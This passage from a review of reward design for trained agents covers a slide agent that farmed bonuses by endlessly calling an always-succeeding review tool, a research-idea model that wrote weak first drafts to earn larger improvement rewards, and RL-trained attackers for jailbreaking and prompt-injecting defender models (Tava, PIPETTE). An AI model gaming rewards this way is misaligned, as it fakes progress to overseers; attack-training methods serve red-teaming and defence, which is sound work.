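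Badly set rewards for individual actions are a much better explanation. Each successful action earned a bonus of 0.01, and the review tool always reported success, even when there were no slides to review. Thirty-five reviews therefore earned 0.35. Kumar and Arunachalam describe their step reward as potential-based shaping, which would have left the best policy unchanged. That description fits the part based on changes in quality, but not the bonus, which the agent could collect repeatedly without changing anything.

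The penalties for failed actions may have mattered even more. During training, a tool call that failed cost a full point. Suppose generating a slide adds 0.1 to the quality score but fails one time in ten. Its average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01

Reviewing is safer and earns more, even without the bonus. The training record supports this explanation, because the highest reward late in training was zero, which Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful reviews.

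Kumar and Arunachalam also blame two other choices. Nothing in the training procedure pulled the agent back towards the starting model, and each group contained only two attempts, so even tiny differences in reward had their full effect. These choices help to explain why the agent could drift so far, but the prices explain why it drifted towards reviewing. They didn't repeat the run with corrected prices, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

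A success prior might have prevented this collapse. The expert created about seven slides per presentation, so an endless series of reviews would have looked nothing like its work. Rewarding resemblance to past successes can discourage obviously useless behaviour as well as good ideas that are unfamiliar.

### What a checkable ending can reveal

When a program can check the final result, researchers can train an agent only on its resemblance to past successes and use the check to grade it afterwards. Deng and colleagues did this with software repairs, and Choudhury did it with InversePRM. Both agents improved, so resemblance to past successes can guide an agent that receives no other useful reward. In both cases, however, the expert had already solved many tasks of the same kind. A record of funded research is less helpful for a question that nobody has answered.

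Success rates on such tasks can also hide a loss of novelty. An agent in ALFWorld gets the same credit for heating a mug in the usual way as in a new way, so its score might not change at all if it stopped trying new methods. The same change would make a research agent much less useful.

The final check also helps developers notice a collapse. According to *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, a collapsed agent can still produce long attempts and many tool calls while repeating almost identical searches. The developers diagnose a collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the outcome reward stops improving. They then resume training from an earlier version of the agent, with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

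The second of these signs is missing without a trustworthy outcome reward. The slide agent's average training reward rose from about −0.6 to about −0.1 while its presentations disappeared, so a developer watching that number would have seen steady improvement.

A checkable task could test more directly whether rewarding resemblance to past successes makes new methods harder to discover. Researchers could remove one successful method from the record, then test the agent on problems that only this method can solve. Comparing it with an agent trained on outcomes alone would show whether the reward had this effect. None of these experiments included such a test. The results might not carry over to research proposals, because the program checking the task would count an unusual solution as a success, while a judge of proposals might not.

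## Experiments with automated red teaming

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes the inputs, another (the defender) responds, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the attack worked. The judge can score an attack in seconds, but no test measures what share of the defender's weaknesses the attacker has found, and a thousand successful attacks may all exploit the same one. Similarly, an agent doing open-ended research can recognise a success but can't tell how much of the space it has searched.

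### Rewarding success alone

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train attackers. The best succeeded on about 90 percent of test requests, but the attacks collapsed onto a few approaches during training. Part of the reward depended on following an assigned strategy, which may have made the attacks more alike.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded only success and let the attacker choose its strategy. For each update, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack received a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. After every second update, the defender learned to refuse some of the successful attacks. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates in each run.

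To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and compared numerical representations of their meaning. If d_b is the average distance between attacks written for request b, the share of the original spread that remains is

spread = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(before training)

A value of 1 means attacks on the same request differ as much as they did at the start. In the table, success is the share of the 26 requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender.

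| Attacker updates | Run 1 spread | Run 1 success | Run 2 spread | Run 2 success | Run 3 spread | Run 3 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.08 | 42% | 0.84 | 4% | 0.79 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.67 | 92% | 0.77 | 38% | 0.79 | 58% |
| 24 | 0.63 | 85% | 0.61 | 58% | 0.63 | 77% |

In every run, the attacker became far more successful while the spread of its attacks fell by more than a third. But in two runs the attacks first became more varied, with spread reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two in run 2. Almost every attack failed at that stage, so training may have moved the attacker away from its usual approach before it settled on another. Run 1 still showed no narrowing after eight updates, so a developer who checked then would have missed the later decline.

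Part of the later decline occurred because the attacks grew longer, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and long attacks tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values were higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. These estimates are rougher, but they still show a clear loss.

All three runs used the same 26 requests, so the results might not hold for other requests. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that spread in every run had fallen clearly below 0.75, the study's threshold for reduced diversity. Stopping then makes the result look more certain than it is, but it probably did not cause the decline, because spread had first dropped below the threshold at least ten updates earlier. Tava never scored the requests set aside for a final test.

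The experiment used no success prior, so it gives a baseline for how much an attacker can narrow when it is rewarded only for succeeding. A prior could reduce or increase this narrowing.

### Where the narrowing began

The defender might have caused the narrowing by learning to block one approach after another. To test this, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a defender that never changed. A second attacker faced a defender that kept learning, as before. A third also faced a defender that kept learning, but this attacker learned at half the usual rate.

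| Training | Spread after 12 updates | Successful attacks | Spread after 24 updates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps learning | 0.891 | 50% | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 61% | 0.519 | 67% |
| Attacker learns at half the rate | 0.995 | 16% | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the unchanging defender, so an adapting defender isn't necessary for narrowing and may delay it. The slower-learning attacker had narrowed less after 12 updates, but it had barely learned to succeed by then, so this doesn't show that slower learning protects against narrowing. At points where 50 to 60 percent of its attacks worked, its spread averaged 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the attacker that learned at the usual rate against an adapting defender.

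These comparisons rest on one run each. The first two attackers trained under identical conditions until after their second update, yet their spreads already differed by 0.16 at that point. The gap of 0.395 after 12 updates is much larger, but establishing how long an adapting defender delays narrowing would take more runs.

Tava also found that successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. This was true at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first. In the new runs, a new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded. Rewarding success alone could therefore lead the attacker to try a narrower range of attacks.

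GRPO can make a modest difference in success rates decisive. Late in the run with an adapting defender, about 85 percent of attacks shared the same opening. These attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time and the rest 52 percent. In a group with this mixture, the average reward is 0.605 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the average advantage of the less common attacks is

(0.52 − 0.605) / 0.49 ≈ −0.17

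Training then makes these attacks rarer, even though they work more than half the time. Tava measured averages between −0.12 and −0.18 for them over five updates of that run.

The family of attacks that became most common was rare at first. In the three earlier runs, it made up only 7 to 8 percent of all attacks over the first three updates, but 18, 15 and 11 percent of the successful ones. By the last three updates, it made up 74, 62 and 41 percent of all attacks. Drift under GRPO could have favoured whichever family was ahead by accident, but the same family gained in every run despite starting behind, and it gained most where its early advantage in success was largest. Differences in success seem to have mattered more than early luck, although three runs are too few to settle this.

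The advantage might come from a real weakness in the defender or from a preference of the judge, and Tava didn't have people check the judge's decisions. The proposed chain from success to reward to narrowing is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether each update made the rewarded attacks more probable. In the earlier runs, a family's overrepresentation among successes barely predicted how much its share grew at the next update.

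Resemblance to earlier successes predicts success on this task, so a success prior that rewards resemblance could be accurate and still narrow the range of attacks further. If developers refitted the prior on the attacker's latest successes, they would be using a set that was already less varied than the attacks as a whole. None of these runs tested such a prior.

### When resemblance increases variety

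Rewarding resemblance doesn't always make attacks more alike. In an older experiment at OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a different goal and example for each task. The attacker then made several attempts in a row. The reward for each attempt multiplied four scores:

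R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length

R_example applied only to the first attempt and rose with that attempt's similarity to the example. A similarity of 0.6 gave a score of 0.18, 0.75 gave 0.5, and 0.9 gave 0.82. R_difference applied to later attempts and fell as an attempt became more similar to its closest earlier attempt. R_length reduced the reward for long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise appear more varied by adding arbitrary text. Because the terms were multiplied, an attack with a very low score for success received little reward, however unusual it was.

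In one version, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal before comparing attacks, so two attacks with different goals but the same style counted as similar. The table shows results for attacks meant to produce unsafe responses. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
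| Prompting with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Reward for differing from recent batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals and resemblance to an example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

When rewarded only for success, the attacker produced nearly the same attack every time. Rewarding resemblance to examples raised overall variety from 0.02 to 0.11, because each task pulled the attacker towards a different example. In another test, with one run per version, the reward for resemblance contributed more to variety than the separate goals did. Pushing later attempts away from earlier ones increased variety further but reduced success somewhat.

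The examples were varied but almost never worked, so this was not a success prior. It still suggests that the effect of a resemblance reward depends on how varied the record is and which part of it each attempt is compared with. A prior fitted to many kinds of success and matched to the task might do less harm than one that pulls every attempt towards the most typical success.

One weakness of the experiment is that a general safety classifier decided which attacks succeeded, regardless of their assigned goals, so the table does not show how often attackers achieved those goals. When Beutel and colleagues measured success against the assigned goals, attackers rewarded for differing from their earlier attempts succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Their attacks were more varied, but largely did not cover the range of harms they had been assigned.

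Results also differed widely between runs, especially for the method that rewarded attacks for differing from recent batches. Its attacks also looked fairly uniform to human readers, despite its higher variety score.

Among later systems, *RedCodeAgent* (2025) retrieves similar past successes and shows them to the attacker as examples, but does not reward it for resembling them. When *AgenticRed* (2026) looks for variety, it assesses candidate systems on how far their attacks are from stored successes, which is the reverse of a success prior.

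Rewarding an attacker for being unlike a set of reference attacks can also backfire. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested such a reward. In one setup, it slightly reduced success on familiar tasks but improved both variety and success on unfamiliar ones. Adding the reward to the settings that had worked best without it made training collapse.

### Varied wording and varied strategy

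An attacker can write thousands of differently worded attacks that all rely on one strategy, so a measure based on wording can miss the lack of variety. In Tava's follow-up study, attacks on the same request shared few three-word phrases at the start of training, and this overlap hardly changed in any run, even as the spread in meaning fell by 30 to 48 percent. Counting broad families of strategy can be too coarse. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even while attacks within each family became more alike.

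Encouraging variety in individual words doesn't solve the problem either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on token entropy. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune. The other stabilised entropy but didn't change the dominant strategy.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It compared two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both encourage varied text, but an attacker can vary its text by rephrasing the same strategy or adding irrelevant words.

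PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. An algorithm then summarises these descriptions as a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, which can be combined to describe more complex attacks. For each new attack, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the closest entries explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating becomes the explainability score E. The additional reward is

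r = success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the dictionary explains completely earns nothing extra, however original its wording, while one that it can't explain at all earns 1. A failed attack earns no extra reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange but useless text.

The developers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps. If they left it fixed, the attacker could find one strategy outside it and keep repeating it indefinitely. If they built it from only recent attacks, the attacker could return to older strategies that were no longer in the dictionary. PIPETTE therefore keeps the old descriptions and adds only new ones that the existing dictionary explains poorly, which also prevents a common strategy from crowding out the rest.

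PIPETTE is close to a refitted success prior with the sign reversed. Both depend on a growing record of the attacker's own successes, but success lowers a strategy's reward under PIPETTE and raises it under the prior. However, PIPETTE doesn't balance the strategies already in its dictionary. Once two are there, neither gets much extra reward, so the attacker can still shift toward whichever succeeds more often.

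### Testing whether the variety is useful

In red teaming, developers can test coverage indirectly by training a defender on the attacks they have found, then trying other kinds of attack. If the first set covered many weaknesses, the new attacks should succeed less often. He et al. did this for two models, training the defender by either reinforcement learning or imitation of safe behaviour. The last two columns give the success rate, on 40 tasks, of the most successful of three unseen kinds of attack, so lower numbers are better.

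| Model and source of attacks | Training tasks beaten | Unseen attacks after reinforcement learning | Unseen attacks after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

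On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found successful attacks for twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but after reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was much easier to fool than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. In the other three comparisons between these methods, the results differed by only one or two tasks out of 40. These results show that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defender, but they don't show that it usually produces a worse one.

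PIPETTE's attacks led to the strongest defender in all four comparisons, three to six tasks ahead of the next best. PIPETTE also beat the most training tasks, so searching for new strategies didn't lower its success in this experiment.

He and colleagues also measured coverage directly by checking how well each method's dictionary explained a separate collection of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at around 0.20 for RL-Hammer, while PIPETTE later reached about 0.60. On Llama-8B, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's scores stagnated or drifted downwards after the first two rebuilds. This measure favours PIPETTE somewhat because its attacker had trained on a reward calculated in the same way. He and colleagues also did not compare the model's ratings with human judgements. The results for the defenders are better evidence because they don't depend on those ratings.

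Even so, the coverage reward may not explain all of the improvement, because PIPETTE also collected more attacks than the other methods and sampled twelve tasks per training step instead of four. He and colleagues didn't train the same attacker without the coverage reward, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from looking for new strategies.

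## Research assistants trained on the record of good research

It can take years to learn whether a research idea is good, so developers who train language models to propose research need a faster source of reward. Some base the reward on published work, some on a small experiment testing each idea, and some on how much the idea differs from earlier work.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as the research community's judgment of an idea. They took 2.1 million papers and paired those of similar age from the same narrow field. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

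They then used GRPO to train a language model, Scientific Judge, to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

The judge was tested on each pair twice, once in each order, and a choice counted as correct only if it was right both times. The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7 percent of pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. On papers from 2025, all published after its training papers, it scored 83.1 percent. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs by the same computer scientist and on pairs about similar topics, so the judge learned more than which authors and broad topics attract citations.

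These figures may overstate how well the judge can separate ideas of similar merit, because the test pairs had wider citation gaps than the training pairs, usually at least 32 citations. The judge also did worse outside its training fields, scoring 70.6 percent on biology papers. Both papers in every training pair came from the same narrow field, so the judge was never trained to compare a water test based on electronics with one based on living cells.

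### Ideas the judge prefers

Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3 percent accuracy, to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

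To test the result, the trained model and its untrained version each proposed an idea for the same paper. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea was better. The table shows how often the trained 30-billion-parameter model won.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Papers from the training period | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
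| Same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Two identical models would each win about half the time. On papers from the training period, using a judge with no citation training raised the model's win rate 23 points above that level, and the citation data added another 8.5 points.

The three voting models received the same instruction as the judge, to decide which paper would have more citations. Their majority vote was right on 84.4 percent of pairs of real papers, but it may be less reliable on ideas from a model trained to win this comparison. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the ideas in experiments.

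They also report no measure of how varied the ideas are, and leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work. The win rates can't show whether the model now proposes the same few kinds of study for every paper. Starting from highly cited papers also keeps the model close to work that has already succeeded.

The reward could also narrow the range of ideas. If the judge ranks eight ideas consistently, their rewards are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The top idea gets an advantage of +1.5 and the bottom one −1.5, even if the judge only slightly prefers one to the other. A pass-or-fail reward has no further effect once every attempt succeeds, but ranking always rewards some ideas more than others. A mild but consistent preference for one kind of idea could therefore eventually crowd out the rest.

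Comparisons also penalise long shots, even if citation counts are a fair measure of new work. Suppose a sensor project would reliably collect 30 citations, while a living-cell project has a one in ten chance of collecting 1,000 and would otherwise collect 5. The living-cell project averages 104.5 citations but loses nine comparisons out of ten, so a judge rewarded for predicting the winner should pick the sensor project every time. Tong and colleagues define an idea's potential impact as its expected number of citations, which would favour the living-cell project, but their training labels record only which paper won.

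### Rubrics taken from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes another way to learn from published research. The developers extract a research goal and a rubric from each paper. The rubric lists requirements and features that the scientists considered important in their solution. The model in training writes a plan for the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against the rubric. The copy has no extra research skill, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

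The human evidence for this method is stronger than the votes for Scientific Thinker, because the judges had no part in the training reward. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans in their field. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's plan to the original model's for 70 percent of goals, and to that of Grok-4-Thinking, a leading commercial model, for 59.6 percent. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports relative improvements of 12 to 22 percent on goals from medical papers and recent preprints, but language models graded those plans. However, a preference between two plans can't show whether the trained model's plans for the same goal have become more alike.

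A rubric can encourage conformity when it requires the method that one successful project happened to use. Suppose a rubric drawn from a paper on water testing requires a plan to detect lead at the legal limit and to explain how to calibrate the electrode. A plan based on living cells can meet the first requirement but not the second, because it has no electrode. A developer could leave the model more freedom by keeping only the requirements that follow from the goal.

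*PaperGym*, which presents another method for training models on papers, warns in its abstract on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* that rubrics can also reward a model for paraphrasing if the question and the rubric come from the same content.

### Running the ideas as experiments

Measured results might seem a safer reward if judges and rubrics favour familiar work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding measured results on two machine learning problems. One was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. The other was to improve a program that uses GRPO to teach a model mathematics. One language model proposed ideas in words, a second turned them into code, and a computer cluster ran the experiments.

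On the 25-minute problem, an idea's reward was 1 divided by the small model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. On the mathematics problem, the reward was the trained model's accuracy. An idea whose code failed to run earned 0 on either problem.

Si and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas. On the 25-minute problem, with 128 ideas per round, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. On the mathematics problem, with 256 ideas per round, it rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round got no better on either problem.

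On the 25-minute problem, the model came to rely on two simple ideas. One replaced the method that keeps numbers inside the network at a stable scale, and the other averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. These two accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. This collapse happened without a success prior, as it did with the attackers rewarded only for success.

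The reward explains much of the result. The unmodified program reached a loss of 3.255, which earned a reward of 0.307. The best idea from a separate search by stronger models reached 3.141, which earned 0.318. A breakthrough therefore raised the reward by only 0.011, while a programming error reduced it to zero. The table compares two ideas with hypothetical chances of running.

| Idea | Reward if it runs | Chance of running | Average reward |
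|---|---|---|---|
| Simple change, no better than the original program | 0.307 | 95% | 0.292 |
| Complex breakthrough | 0.318 | 60% | 0.191 |

More reliable code, rather than better research, could account for the whole rise in the average. If every idea that ran had just matched the original program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63 percent of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80 percent did.

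The length of the model's reasoning fits this explanation. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run than those that followed short reasoning. The reasoning then shrank rapidly, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which the coding model was more likely to get wrong.

A reward for improvement over the original program might have worked better. In the example, the simple change would then average 0 and the breakthrough about 0.007. The small size of these rewards wouldn't matter, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

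### Remedies that did not raise the reward

Si and colleagues instead tried three other changes on the mathematics problem and stopped each run early when they saw no clear gain. In one, the model saw ideas from the previous round before proposing new ones, but this brought no significant improvement in the early rounds.

Another change added a reward for length. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward also stopped rising. The length reward could reach 0.3, more than the average idea received for accuracy at the start of training, so the model could gain as much by writing more as by having a decent idea.

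The third change penalised ideas that shared many words with those from the previous round. The overlap stayed steady, and the reward for accuracy rose about as fast as it had without the penalty. Si and colleagues had hoped for a faster rise, but preserving variety without lowering the average would still be useful. The run doesn't show that the penalty preserved variety, because a model can reduce the overlap by rewording the same idea. Si and colleagues also did not test the penalty on the 25-minute problem, where the 119 repeated ideas occurred.

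### Searching without retraining

Past successes did help when the models used them as material for new ideas. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues left the models' parameters unchanged and ran a ten-round search. For part of each batch, the model combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the original program. For the rest, it was given a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The split was even at first, then shifted towards combining successes.

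This search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent that the best student achieved when a Stanford course set the same task. On the other problem, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. In a test with GPT-5, the search also found better ideas than the same number of independent attempts.

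A search keeps its best idea even if later ones are worse, whereas a retrained model has to be able to produce the idea again. However, the search used stronger models than the training experiment, so the comparison doesn't prove that retraining caused the difference.

The search could also get stuck on an early success. On the mathematics problem, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler training formula beat standard GRPO, and it used that formula in every later round. Its best result came in round two. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas for longer, although it never matched Sonnet's best result on that problem.

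### Rewarding distance from earlier work

Kargupta and colleagues trained an agent to write research proposals that differ from earlier work. They gave it only the titles of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (4,414 for training), so that it couldn't copy the funded solutions. A language model scores each proposal's feasibility, relevance and distance from earlier work by splitting it into separate ideas and comparing them with the closest papers it can find.

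Distance and relevance are averages over the ideas, but feasibility is the lowest score among the phases. If three phases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the proposal gets 0.2 for feasibility, whereas an average would give it 0.63. So the agent can't make up for one impossible phase with several routine ones.

The agent also chooses a creativity level for most of its actions. In a search, the lowest level means looking up the proposal's own terms, and the highest means looking in distant fields.

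For each test topic, Kargupta and colleagues had a language model reconstruct a plausible proposal for the funded project. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Judge predicted whether this proposal or the agent's would attract more citations. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model won 0.5 percent of these comparisons and the trained agent won 29.9 percent. An untrained agent with the same actions won 1.9 percent, so the gain came mainly from training.

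The agent received no reward for predicted citations, so the result suggests that a reward for distance can also improve expected impact if it includes feasibility and relevance. Still, the judge preferred the funded project about 70 percent of the time. The agent's win rate for originality rose from 2.5 to 56.3 percent, but this is weaker evidence because originality is close to what the training rewarded, and models from the same GPT family supplied both the reward and the evaluation.

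To measure variety, Kargupta and colleagues sorted the proposals into seven kinds of research idea and, separately, seven kinds of contribution. A score of 1 means that the proposals are spread evenly across all seven kinds. Every trained agent in the table received the same reward for its finished proposal.

| Agent | Variety of ideas | Variety of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no actions | 0.738 | 0.370 |
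| Trained, creativity levels change only the randomness of the text | 0.792 | 0.339 |
| Trained, no creativity levels | 0.888 | 0.390 |
| Trained, creativity levels described in words | 0.943 | 0.425 |
| The same, plus rewards for steps | 0.853 | 0.362 |

The proposals became more varied, so training on a judge's scores doesn't always narrow them. But the reward for distance can't fully explain the increase, since variety differed considerably between agents with the same reward. The comparison also lacks an untrained agent with the full set of actions, so the actions might have produced much of the increase.

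The scores measure variety across topics. An agent that answers one problem with a new theory and another with a new instrument would score well, even if it always gave the same answer to the same problem. A laboratory that wants ten different ways to detect lead would need a different test.

Kargupta and colleagues also credit their practice of sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random alternative early in training. They report that variety of ideas fell from 0.943 to 0.844 without it. However, their results list the version without random actions under the agent with step rewards, which scored 0.853. If that agent is the right comparison, the random actions made almost no difference to variety.

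For comparison, they measured GIANTS, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to anticipate insights from earlier papers. It scored 0.773 for ideas and 0.347 for contributions, close to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. These scores show no sign of severe collapse, but without scores for GIANTS before its training, it is unclear whether that training narrowed its output.

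### When the steps earned rewards too

Half of each step reward in the last row of the table measured whether the action opened a new direction compared with the agent's earlier actions, and half measured how much the action contributed to the finished proposal. Neither half depended on past successes. The agent's total reward was the average of these step rewards and the usual score for the proposal.

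With the step rewards, the agent's win rate for originality rose by 5.3 points, to 61.6 percent, while its win rate for predicted citations fell by 3.7 points, to 26.2 percent. Both changes are small, and the test set had fewer than 500 topics, so chance could explain much of them. The loss of variety was more noticeable, leaving the agent's contributions slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

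The agent trained with step rewards often chose to overturn an assumption, which readily opens a new direction. Each resulting proposal can look original on its own, even though they all share the same approach. The reward compared each step only with earlier steps in the same attempt, so nothing discouraged the agent from making the same surprising move on every topic.

The same step rewards made the agent without creativity levels much worse. Its win rate fell from 46.6 to 6.5 percent for originality and from 24.9 to 2.1 percent for predicted citations. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that step rewards help only if the agent has clearly different ways of being creative. These losses are far too large to be chance, so step rewards can do serious harm even when they don't measure resemblance to past successes.

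### What papers leave out

Most of these rewards assess only the finished idea, not the steps the agent took to reach it. A success prior that scored each step would be hard to build from published research, because papers describe finished work and usually leave out the dead ends. They therefore contain few examples of what a successful project looked like at step 20. Scientific Judge learned from titles and abstracts alone, so if a developer used it to score drafts, it might rank a polished but routine idea above a vague but very promising one.

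Kargupta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by judging each step's contribution only after the proposal was finished. This gives the judge more information, but its assessment of the steps then depends on its assessment of the proposal. If it underrates a living-cell proposal, it may also underrate the search that led to it.

### Rewarding successive drafts

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, come closest to rewarding the steps of research for resembling a success. They take a published paper, summarise the work it cites, and ask a 14-billion-parameter model for the next idea. The model writes a draft, receives comments from a second model and revises it several times. A third model, the scorer, compares each draft with the previous one and rates both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the sum of the improvements:

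R = Σ [s(y_k) − s(y_{k−1})]

Here y_k is the draft after k revisions and s is its score. Fan and colleagues present this as a way to avoid relying on a single correct answer, but the scorer is given the published paper's idea and told to judge how close each draft comes to it. The record therefore consists of one success, chosen to match the task. The scorer's instructions also discourage overly ambitious scope and combining several complex techniques without explaining how they fit together. This guidance could lower the scores of unusual ideas.

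If a draft keeps the same score from one comparison to the next, the scores in between cancel and the total is the last score minus the first. This looks like potential-based shaping, but there the starting point is the same for every attempt. Here the model writes the first draft itself, so it can earn more by starting badly:

| | First draft | Last draft | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak start | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
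| Strong start | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The strong start leads to a better idea but earns less than half as much. Fan and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour. Early in training, very short first drafts brought larger improvements, and later the model wrote longer and longer revisions to keep earning rewards. The researchers then penalised ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000. This rules out the crudest tricks, but a model can still write a weak first draft of 3,000 characters. Scoring a blank page as 0 and counting the first draft as an improvement on it would remove the incentive to start weak, because the total reward would then equal the last draft's score.

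Even then, the scores might not cancel exactly, because the scorer rates drafts in pairs. A draft could get 0.6 when paired with a weak predecessor and 0.5 when paired with a strong successor. The 0.1 difference would stay in the total, and the model could gain a similar amount at every revision.

DeepInnovator measures improvement step by step, but it adds up the improvements and uses the total to calculate a single advantage for the whole attempt. Training therefore reinforces a useless revision as strongly as a useful one in the same attempt. With the alarm-setting agents, adding progress to the whole attempt's score in this way did not reliably beat plain GRPO.

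To keep the model from learning to flatter its grader, Fan and colleagues separated the model that writes comments from the scorer. But the commenting model's instructions include the published idea as an example, so its comments could hint at the answer during training. The model being trained might then learn to follow hints that it won't get on new questions.

### Closeness to a published idea and novelty

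Despite these flaws, the trained model's ideas seemed more novel than those of its untrained version. A panel of language models judged them more novel 81 percent of the time. Nine experts in law, education and biotechnology, fields the model was not trained on, preferred its ideas for novelty in 32 of 40 clear choices. When the experts compared the trained model with GPT-4o, a much larger model, they preferred the trained model for novelty in 24 of 41 choices but for feasibility in only 9 of 35.

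An untrained model of this size may mostly write vague or obvious ideas, so moving towards a real paper could easily make its work more novel. The same reward might hold back a model that already has better ideas. Fan and colleagues didn't train a version on the last draft's score alone, so the results don't show what rewarding the improvements added. They also didn't measure whether ideas became more alike from one attempt to the next.

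An experiment that used no reward gives some idea of how published work affects stronger models. In *Graphs of Research*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ideas of 498 conference papers from summaries of the work each paper cited and how that work was connected. As with DeepInnovator, training improved novelty, raising the score in a three-way comparison from the untrained model's 0.48 to 0.74.

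Gao and colleagues also gave the same summaries to GPT-4o, without training it, and told it to derive its ideas from them. They compared these ideas with those from an existing method, in which GPT-4o sees a plain list of papers and proposes ideas freely. For novelty, the ideas based on the summaries won none of the 50 comparisons, tied 13 and lost 37. For feasibility, they won 38, tied 6 and lost 6. Both methods used the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap in novelty, but the free method also generated many ideas and kept the best, which may explain part of it. Working closely from the record seems to have made GPT-4o's ideas more practical and less new.

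## Whether the record of success undervalues new work

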